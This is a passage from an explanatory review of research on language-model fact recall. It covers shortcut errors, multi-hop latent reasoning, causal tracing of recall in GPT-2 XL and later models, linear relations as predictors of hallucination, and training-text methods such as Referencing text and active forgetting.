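| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

In 36 to 80 percent of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. But the last column is a poor measure of how strongly a model follows shortcuts. Gemini has the highest shares because it knew almost all the facts, so few of its errors could come from ignorance. Gemini is also hard to compare with the other models because the team used it to write the questions.

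A model can easily answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, which could account for many of these errors. Claude with low thinking got exactly one of the two facts right on 667 questions, and chose the wrong scientist on 266 of them. Suppose it knew one fact and guessed the other on all 667. About as many guesses would have been right, producing another 667 questions on which it seemed to know both facts. At the same error rate, those questions would account for about 266 of the 424 errors it made despite getting both facts right. For Gemini with high thinking, lucky guesses would account for only 18 of 74 such errors by the same calculation. The evidence therefore still supports the claim that models fail to use facts they know, but the published shares probably overstate how often this happens.

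When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst, DeepSeek without reasoning, had an error rate of 3.4 percent. The models could therefore compare the two scientists when given the facts, and mainly had trouble recalling and applying those facts while answering.

Fame doesn't seem to be the cue that misled the models. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 percent of the questions, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. However, models tend to know more about famous people, which could hide a preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, field or institution, although they didn't measure such links.

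Their theory attributes these errors to how often associations appear in the training text. It includes a proof that a model follows the shortcut if it was common enough in that text, but the proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change which of the two candidates seems more likely. That assumption rules out most of the effect the excluding fact could have, so the proof shows what happens if a model ignores the fact but doesn't show that models do ignore it.

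One example of key-selection bias is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, the error rates were 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 percent for GPT, 16.2 percent for Claude and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek without reasoning. Some of the expected answers are debatable, such as the one to whether you should message a busy lighting operator or tap them on the shoulder.

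### Questions that need two facts

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. A shortcut can replace both steps. If a prompt asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "United States" just because her name often appears with that country. The answer is correct, but the model may not have recalled her birth year or the host.

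In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" made a model internally recall Stevie Wonder, and whether strengthening that recall helped it use what it knew about his mother. For some types of relation, they found this two-step route in more than 80 percent of prompts. On average, though, they found substantial evidence only for the first step, and only that step improved with model size.

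Invented facts make shortcuts easier to rule out, because no earlier text links the names. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The failure may therefore come more from how models learn facts in fine-tuning than from a general inability to reason in two steps.

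More recent models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and they had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent, while always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5 percent. The prompts behind the Opus 4 and Gemini scores ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more room for computation but no extra information. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46 percent. Gemini's results are less certain because users can't officially turn off its reasoning, and Greenblatt couldn't fully rule out hidden reasoning.

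In October 2026, combining facts from memory was still much harder for models than combining facts in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning turned off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models combined up to three of them at least 94 percent of the time. When they had to recall the facts, they combined two only 37 to 64 percent of the time and four at most 12 percent, although they knew every fact involved. A model can therefore know each fact separately and still fail a question that requires combining them, though these failures don't prove that the models used shortcuts.

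### Facts that models store but don't say

A model may even fail to produce a single fact that it has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 sampled answers to each. They then measured knowledge by how often a scoring method put a right answer above a wrong one:

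$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

One set of scores came from the probabilities that the model gave to its words. Another came from a simple classifier trained to recognize right answers from the model's internal activity. The classifier's scores showed more knowledge than the probabilities did in all three models, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

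In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, as the multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse also suggest. The classifier was also trained on about 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, so it may have picked up general signs of a right answer as well as the stored fact.

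Reasoning can help a model recall some facts that it misses when answering directly. Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers to each question with reasoning on and off. Reasoning consistently raised the share of questions with at least one right answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, since a model that tries more varied answers is more likely to hit the right one. Simple questions benefited about as much as those that required several steps, so the gains don't seem to come mainly from breaking a question into parts.

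Recalling related facts can help a model answer correctly. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and put the list in the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer. The model again named Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king.

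This resembles the misprimes that led BERT to answer "Kiev", except that the added text now makes the right answer more likely. Reasoning can therefore help by supplying better associations, without necessarily replacing association with logic. False recalled facts can mislead the model in the same way. On SimpleQA, 41.4 percent of final answers were right when every recalled fact was true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false recalled facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained in comparisons of answers to the same question.

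### What scale and reasoning have changed

Scale has mainly increased the number of facts that models store. Calderon and colleagues found that in the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models stored but couldn't recall directly rose with size to as much as 40 percent. This is partly because a model has to store a fact before it can fail to recall it. In GPT-5.2, such recall failures made up more than 70 percent of the errors that remained after reasoning.

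Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least popular Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for the most popular. Even with reasoning, the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall 11 to 12 percent of all facts. More reasoning isn't always better. On the questions about scientists, high thinking cut Claude's error rate by about three-quarters, but barely helped GPT-5.2 and slightly hurt Gemini.

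The models in both studies are older than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 68 percent on Artificial Analysis's recall benchmark. That score doesn't separate false answers from questions the model declined to answer. It also doesn't measure how often the model knew a fact but followed a shortcut anyway, because the benchmark doesn't test the same fact in different ways.

A falling error rate doesn't show that a model is relying on what it knows, because shortcuts can also produce correct answers. A model that always named the more popular country would get 68 percent of Lehmann and colleagues' population questions right without knowing any populations, and better associations could raise its score further. Their balanced questions are more informative because following a cue is wrong as often as it is right. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering those questions, the effects of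 name order, popularity and co-occurrence became negligible. In Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning weakened the effect of name order, but it still had a decisive influence on the model's answers.

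## Recall and heuristics inside the network

GPT-2 XL predicts that Serok Nuvrome, an invented person, is a citizen of Ukraine about as consistently as it recalls that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore. If recall and heuristics are different computations, the two answers should depend on different parts of the network, and researchers could tell them apart by looking inside the model. If the same mechanism produces both answers from different amounts of information, telling them apart will be much harder.

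### Layers, attention and MLP blocks

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, like BERT and most later language models. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each adds two things to a token's vector:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention block computes $a_i^{(l)}$ from the vectors of this token and the tokens before it, so it can move information from earlier tokens to this one. Its several attention heads work in parallel and can each move different information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block computes $m_i^{(l)}$ from this token's vector alone. The model predicts the next word from the vector of the prompt's last token after the final layer.

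Before a model can predict "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of", attention has to carry information about the Space Needle to the last token, "of". GPT-2 XL splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the first position where a vector can reflect the whole name. This makes the last token of the subject a natural place to look for a stored fact.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter for an answer. The method runs the same prompt three times:

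1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the subject's vectors before the first layer. The model can no longer tell who or what the subject is, and the probability of the original answer usually falls.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the noised run but restore one hidden state to its saved value.

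The indirect effect of a state is the probability that comes back when the researchers restore it:

$$\text{IE}(h_i^{(l)}) = P_{\text{patched}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

Here $o$ is the answer from the clean run. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 percent in the clean run and 0.1 percent in the noised run. If restoring one state raised the noised-run probability to 40 percent (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 39.9 percentage points.

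When researchers trace MLP or attention blocks separately, restoring a single layer has little effect, so they restore several neighboring layers at once (ten in the Seattle example). A trace can therefore locate a region of the network but not an exact layer.

### The middle-layer account

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 points on average, and restoring the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the MLP blocks. Restoring their output at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Late layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model predicts its answer there.

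In a further test, the team restored a hidden state but kept the MLP blocks at that position in their noised condition. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, which suggests that those layers influence the answer through the MLP blocks above them. Doing the same with the attention blocks did not reduce the effect as much.

Meng and colleagues propose that the middle MLP blocks work like a lookup table. A vector that identifies the subject goes in, memorized properties of the subject come out, and attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

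The edits show that these weights can hold a fact, but not that they held the original one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that editing other weights can also change a fact. Saynova and colleagues respond that where a model stores a fact and where best to edit it may be different questions, so this result doesn't invalidate tracing.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from the subject's name to the answer. They describe three steps:

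1. Early and middle MLP blocks enrich the vector of the subject's last token with information about the subject.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the matching piece of information from the subject's vector.

To examine the first step, the team translated the subject's vector into a ranked list of words. In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30 percent.

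To study the other steps, the team blocked the last token from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. This effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject. In 68 percent of prompts, the output of at least one attention block in GPT-2 XL ranked the final answer first. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector at that point, so the last step does much more than copy the word most strongly associated with the subject.

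This account gives attention a larger role than the lookup-table account does. In about 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one attention head linked the subject to the answer.

The enriched vector also contains words that are related to the subject but aren't facts about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues counted a word as related if it appeared in Wikipedia text about the subject, which is itself a kind of co-occurrence. If the last step selected poorly from such a list, the model could give "Bangkok" as Sukarno's birthplace. This relevant but false completion would come from the same three steps as a true one. The team analyzed only correct answers, so their results can't show whether this happens.

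*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of contributions from the subject and the relation. For prompts about the sports of Michael Jordan and Mike Trout, one attention head ranked the right sport first based on the subject's tokens and second based on the relation's tokens. Part of the relation's contribution came from the subject, because earlier attention had copied information about the subject to the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked this copying, the right sport's rank based on the relation's tokens fell to fourth for Trout but rose to first for Jordan. This kind of sum has no sharp boundary between recall and association, because a weak contribution from the fact can add to a strong one from something else.

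### Later models

Tracing in other models mostly finds a similar pattern, though the balance between attention and MLP blocks differs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found this pattern in GPT-J, along with a strong effect of the earliest attention layers at the subject's last token. The paper attributes this effect to the model joining the pieces of a name together before recall.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference in models based on Qwen, where the earliest attention blocks contributed more to recall than the MLP blocks did. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including Qwen, and found that MLP blocks at the subject's last token were the main early site in all of them. Early attention made only a secondary contribution in Qwen and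 in Dream, a model built from it. Both studies found that early processing of the subject matters in Qwen, but they disagree on whether attention or MLP blocks contribute more.

In some models, a single neuron may give access to all of the model's stored facts about a subject. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found such neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing one made the model lose its facts about one person or thing. For questions the model could normally answer, activating that neuron alone was mostly enough to recover the answer. The neurons also tolerated variations in how the name was written, which is some evidence that the model identifies the subject and doesn't rely only on the form of the name, as a name cue would. The effect was weaker and less consistent in most other model families.

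### Tracing each kind of completion

For GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues used the CounterFact prompts that mix recalled facts with possible heuristics. To find out whether such mixtures affect the results, Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 examples of each kind of completion separately. They also adjusted for the fact that noise removes more probability from some answers than from others:

$$\text{NIE}(h_i^{(l)}) = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}{|P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)|}$$

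This normalized indirect effect is the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers. In the Seattle example, it would be 39.9 out of 92.2 points, or 43 percent. The table lists the positions where restoring MLP states in GPT-2 XL had the largest effects.

| Kind of completion | Most important states |
|---|---|
| Generic text | No single peak, though the prompt's last token matters most in late layers |
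| Guesswork | The prompt's last token in late layers, with a smaller rise at the subject's last token in middle layers |
| Heuristic recall | Several peaks of similar height: the prompt's last token in late layers, and subject tokens in both early and middle layers |
| Exact recall | One clear peak at the subject's last token in middle layers |
| Mixture of the last three | A peak at the subject's last token in middle layers |

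The peak described by the middle-layer account was decisive only for exact recall. It also appeared in the mixed sample, although exact recall made up only a third of the examples, because one strong peak can easily remain visible when averaged with two flatter patterns. A researcher who saw only the mixed results would wrongly apply the middle-layer account to the other two thirds. For exact recall, the results support Meng and colleagues, since the peak was higher there than in the mixed sample. The two Llama 2 models generally showed the same differences.

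Heuristic recall also varies with the type of heuristic. The prompt's last token mattered more, relative to the subject's last token, when the template favored the answer than when the name suggested it. This makes sense, because a model that follows the template relies less on the subject.

Saynova and colleagues caution that tracing alone can't establish which computation the model uses, because the method may behave differently on different data. In 22 of the CounterFact prompts, for example, adding noise to the subject made the original answer more likely, so tracing had no lost probability to restore. Several of these prompts were about someone's religion, and the model completed each of those with "Islam". The prompt's last token also became more important when the answer had a low probability.

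Another problem is that the exact-recall examples use real subjects, while the heuristic-recall examples use invented ones. A model can't recall facts about a name it has never encountered, so one would expect unfamiliar names alone to produce a weaker middle-layer peak. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a model knows about a person but follows a surface cue anyway. Testing this would require tracing prompts about the same real people, some that produce true answers and some that produce false answers suggested by their names.

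These results are good evidence that processing the subject in the middle layers matters more when a model knows the subject. They are much weaker evidence for a separate heuristic mechanism.

### The same fact in different question formats

Even exact recall may not draw on one general store of facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one question format can also use it in others. They tested 105 checkpoints saved during the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. Each fact appeared in six formats: sentence completion, filling in a blank, open questions, multiple choice, choosing the incorrect option, and judging whether a statement is true.

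Suppose the model can answer an open question about the capital of France at version 20, and becomes generally competent at filling in blanks at version 30. If both formats use the same stored fact, the model should be able to fill in the blank about France by version 30. In general, the prediction is

$$E(f,t) \le \max\left(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\right)$$

where $E(f,t)$ is the first version that reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first that gives it in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first that can handle format $t$ in general. The researchers counted the model as competent in a format once it could reliably give 25 percent of the facts in it.

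The prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that the team could test. For a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, it failed for 50.3 percent. With a stricter standard for a reliable answer, the failure rate was 49.2 percent for the smaller model and 33.5 percent for the larger one, though the team could test fewer pairs.

Some of these failures don't require separate stores, since a single weak memory could be enough to answer a multiple-choice question but not an open one. The results partly fit this explanation. When the model had learned to recognize or judge a fact, the fact appeared on time in other formats in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, excluding those where the other format was true-or-false judgment. For facts the model could already produce, the figure was 40 to 90 percent. But even the higher range leaves many failures that differences in difficulty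 may not explain.

Elhelo and colleagues also looked for separate components inside four OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. For each fact and format, they trained a mask to select a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons whose removal would make the model fail on that fact in that format, without affecting other facts or other formats.

In tests on countries' official languages with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, removing the selected components cut performance on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89 percent. Performance fell by at most 8 percent on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. When the country's name was hidden, restoring only the selected components to their normal activity recovered 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy.

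These numbers come from a search for specific components, so they show that such components exist but not that most of the network works this way. The team tested the masks on wordings it hadn't used to train them, so the masks don't depend on exact sentences. However, a component may be necessary because it carries a fact to the answer in one format, not because it stores the fact. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other components may contribute to the same fact, and they tested mainly well-known facts.

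Separate recall routes could help explain why reasoning recovers facts that a model can't give directly. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered questions about which country a landmark is in, removing the components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent without reasoning, but only 12 to 30 percent with it. Removing the most important components for another format lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent without reasoning, but 11 to 31 percent with it. The model apparently uses several routes when it reasons, so losing any one matters less.

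A fact that a model can use in only one format falls between a bare association and a full factual association. For example, the model may have memorized that Paris is the capital of France, and even answer many wordings of an open question about it correctly, but be unable to use the fact when judging whether a statement is true.

### Relations that make invented answers easy

The relation in a question also affects how readily a model answers when it has no fact to recall. Some relations have a simple internal form. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* gives the example of "plays". If this relation is linear, a single formula can turn the vectors for musicians into the vectors for their instruments, such as "Miles Davis" into "trumpet".

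Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest that such formulas make it easy to produce an answer for a subject the model has never seen. For each relation $r$, they fit a matrix $W_r$ and a vector $b_r$ that turn a subject's vector $s$ into an estimate of the object's vector:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

They then measured linearity on real facts that they had not used for fitting:

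$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a higher $\Delta\cos$ means the formula brings the subject's vector closer to the right answer.

The team compared linearity with how often models answered questions about invented subjects instead of declining. The first version of the test, SyntHal, had 6,000 invented entities and six relations. In January 2026 results, the correlation was 0.78 to 0.82 across four models. A revised version has 15 relations with 200 questions each, and the correlations now range from 0.58 to 0.84. Linearity is therefore a good predictor of invented answers in some models and a moderate one in others. The correlation was 0.58 in a much larger Mistral model with 123 billion parameters.

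| Question about an invented subject | Linearity of the relation | A model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What country is Tedoso Hall in? | 0.94 | United States |
| Which constellation is Bolo-03459 part of? | 0.92 | Scorpius |
| Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? | 0.62 | Golan Vekstein |

Linearity also predicted whether wrong answers about real subjects were plausible, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For highly linear relations, models tended to name real things of the right type. Asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, one model answered "Nike", presumably because of the word "shoe". For less linear relations, models more often invented names. For example, one answer for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin was "Salomon Menuhin", which still reuses the surname.

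A network could thus implement a surface heuristic as a formula that accepts any subject. But Lu and colleagues haven't shown that models use the formula when they invent an answer. Linear relations such as a landmark's country also tend to have a limited set of common answers, which makes guessing easier for any model. Linearity still helped predict invented answers after the team accounted for simple measures of how limited the answers were, but they say they can't fully separate the two explanations. They also told all the models to answer with a single short phrase, which may have made them less likely to decline.

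The same linear structure also seems to help models recall real facts. Models answered questions about real subjects correctly more often when the relation was highly linear. If the formula contributes to both recalled and heuristic answers, then recall and heuristics share part of their mechanism and differ partly in how much information the subject's vector contains.

### Familiar names and missing facts

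An assistant can avoid inventing an answer if it recognizes that it doesn't know the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signals of this recognition in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions correspond to recognizable concepts.

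The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some directions were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. One direction was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", but not for the real names.

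Changing these signals changed the models' behavior. Strengthening the signal for unknown subjects made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 decline to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the signal for known subjects instead made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The signals were present before developers trained the model as an assistant, which suggests that this training put them to a new use.

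The signals also affected the last of the three steps that Geva and colleagues describe, in which attention heads extract the fact. These heads attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Strengthening the signal for unknown subjects reduced this attention, even when the subject was known. Unfamiliar names may therefore produce a different trace partly because the model uses its normal recall route less. These experiments used very large changes, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were smaller in the larger Gemma 2 model.

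In 2025, Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because "can't answer" signals are active whenever the assistant receives a question. Signals for familiar subjects suppress the "can't answer" signals. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When the researchers activated the signals for familiar subjects, it named a seemingly random sport instead.

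This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the signals for known subjects were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. They suppressed the tendency to decline, and the model named a paper that fit Karpathy's field. When the researchers inhibited these signals strongly enough, the model declined. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

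In this case, the subject's familiar name was enough to trigger an answer without knowledge of the fact, and an association supplied one of the right type and on the right topic. But this mechanism is only part of the explanation. Activating the signals for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline to name Michael Jordan's sport, and the invented subjects in SyntHal received many answers even though they were unfamiliar.

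Models do seem to have some information about whether they know the particular fact a question asks about. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered, and found a direction in its internal state that was more active before wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, this signal would tell them apart about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so it would still miss many false answers.

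False completions that come from strong associations may be the hardest to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on stored associations with the prompt from those that don't, and argues that the first group can resemble correct recall internally. It concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is using stored knowledge rather than whether the answer is true. About 15 percent of false answers fell into the first group, but this is probably an undercount, because an answer qualified only if it depended on such associations more than the average correct answer did.

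This seems to conflict with Saynova and colleagues' finding that exact and heuristic recall leave different traces. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the model has many stored associations for Karpathy's name and none for an invented one. A false answer about a familiar person can therefore involve real recall of the person's field, colleagues or country, which a recall detector would pick up.

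## Remedies in the training text

False completions from strong associations are hard to detect in a trained model, so some researchers try to prevent them by changing the training text. Kang and Choi's debiased fine-tuning and Kassner and Schütze's balanced text helped little with facts missing from the training text. Later researchers kept the facts and changed how the text expresses them.

### Why plain statements teach the association first

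Suppose a model trains on the sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", in which both names are invented. To predict "Copperton", the model could learn that the city is Andoria's capital, or just that the word appears with "Andoria" and "capital". Either way, the loss falls by the same amount. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues argue that models learn the co-occurrence first because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns sooner than complex ones.

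The association can then block further learning. Any text is partly unpredictable, so no model can push its average loss below a certain floor. If the association alone brings the loss down to this floor, more training on the same sentences hardly changes the model's parameters, and the model does not learn the relation well however often the sentences appear.

### Narrative and Referencing text

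To test this, Zhang and colleagues invented 20 countries with capitals and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. They wrote two versions of the training text. The Narrative text states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of France is Paris" (real names are used here for clarity). The Referencing text never states the fact. One of its three templates colors London red, Paris green and Rome blue, then adds that the capital city of France is colored in green. The colors change from passage to passage, so the model can't reliably predict "green" unless it can connect France with Paris. The other two templates are multiple-choice questions in which the model has to predict the letter of the right answer.

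After fine-tuning models on one text or the other, the team measured two ratios:

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{London} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}$$

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is not})}$$

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. One that has learned only the association scores high on the first but close to 1 on the second, the negation ratio. For example, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent after "is" and 88 percent after "is not" has a negation ratio of 1.02. Models trained on the Narrative text scored high only on the first ratio, even with ten wordings per fact, while those trained on the Referencing text scored well above 1 on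 both.

The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on questions about the invented facts.

| Task | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
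| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The 70-billion-parameter version had nearly the same gap on two-step questions (35.0 against 91.2 percent), so a larger model didn't solve the problem. According to the paper, the multiple-choice comparison is meaningless because the Referencing text contains questions of that kind. The advantage in indirect reasoning is also less impressive than it looks, since guessing between two animals would score 50 percent.

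The other results are strong evidence that Referencing text makes facts easier to use, but weaker evidence that the model has learned the relation. Copperton appears in every Referencing passage about Andoria, while the other cities vary, so it still co-occurs with Andoria more often than any other city does across the whole text. Each country also has only one city that belongs to it. A model could therefore answer the reverse and two-step questions using a flexible link between "Andoria" and "Copperton", without representing "capital".

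Only the negation ratio tests whether the relation matters, and it is slightly biased toward the Referencing text. The Narrative text trains the model to produce "Copperton" right after "The capital city of Andoria is", which makes the model more likely to produce it even when "not" follows "is". The Referencing text never contains that sentence. A better test would give each country a largest city as well as a capital, and check whether the model confuses the two.

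Another test used real facts from MQuAKE-T, a dataset of recent additions to Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 3 8B answered 27.4 percent of the multi-hop questions, which require combining facts, correctly. Training on the original statements raised this to 61.3 percent, and training on Referencing text raised it to 74.6 percent. Accuracy on single facts was about 98 percent with either text. The advantage of Referencing text was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 85.7 percent with it and 77.9 percent with the original statements.

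### Resetting layers and active forgetting

Zhang and colleagues reset some of the layers to their weights from before fine-tuning to find out where the models had stored what they learned. If resetting certain layers makes performance on a task collapse, the task depended on what those layers had learned. After training on Narrative text, answers to simple questions depended on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. After training on Referencing text, both depended on the lowest third. The team concludes that the middle layers store co-occurrence and the lower layers store factual associations.

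This led to a method called active forgetting, which needs no new text. It involves fine-tuning the model on plain statements, resetting the upper two-thirds of its layers, and fine-tuning it again on the same statements. The reset removes much of the learned association, so the loss jumps and the lower layers can continue learning.

| Training of LLaMA 3 8B | Two-step questions, invented facts | Multi-hop questions, MQuAKE-T | Multi-hop questions, Wikipedia articles |
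|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements or articles | 38.8% | 61.3% | 30.9% |
| The same text, lower layers only | 40.5% | 59.6% | 30.1% |
| The same text, active forgetting | 51.2% | 66.2% | 33.0% |
| Referencing text | 92.5% | 74.6% | – |

Active forgetting helped in all three tests, but much less than Referencing text did in the two where the team tried both. Training only the lower layers didn't help. The team thinks the model then learns the co-occurrence in those layers instead. If so, the lower layers aren't reserved for facts, and a fact's location doesn't reliably show whether the model can use it. The comparison doesn't include resetting a different set of layers, so it can't show whether the choice of layers matters or whether any partial reset followed by more training would work as well.

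### The lower third and the middle layers

The claim that usable facts sit in the lowest third of the layers differs mostly in terminology from the finding of Meng and colleagues, who traced recall to the middle layers. They found the strongest effect at the subject's last token at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, just inside the lowest third. Zhang and colleagues support their result by citing work on editing facts, which succeeds best in roughly the first eight of 32 layers.

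The methods also measure different things. Causal tracing finds the hidden states that matter when a model recalls a fact from pretraining, while resetting layers finds the weights that fine-tuning changed. A model could store a fact in one place during pretraining and a new one elsewhere during fine-tuning.

Disagreement remains over what the layers above the lowest third do. According to Geva and colleagues, attention heads in these layers extract the requested fact from the subject's vector. Fine-tuning on Narrative text may have changed this extraction step so that it works only for simple questions. If so, resetting the middle layers would ruin the answers to simple questions even if those layers stored no co-occurrences.

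Layer order may also explain why early storage helps with two-step questions. A model has to find Copperton before it can look up the city's animal, and if it finds the city only in the middle layers, few layers remain for the second lookup. But early recall may not be enough. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models that had stored both facts correctly still failed when the second step fell outside the patterns they had trained on, and it attributed the failures to what the upper layers learn from single facts.

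### Describing the same person in several ways

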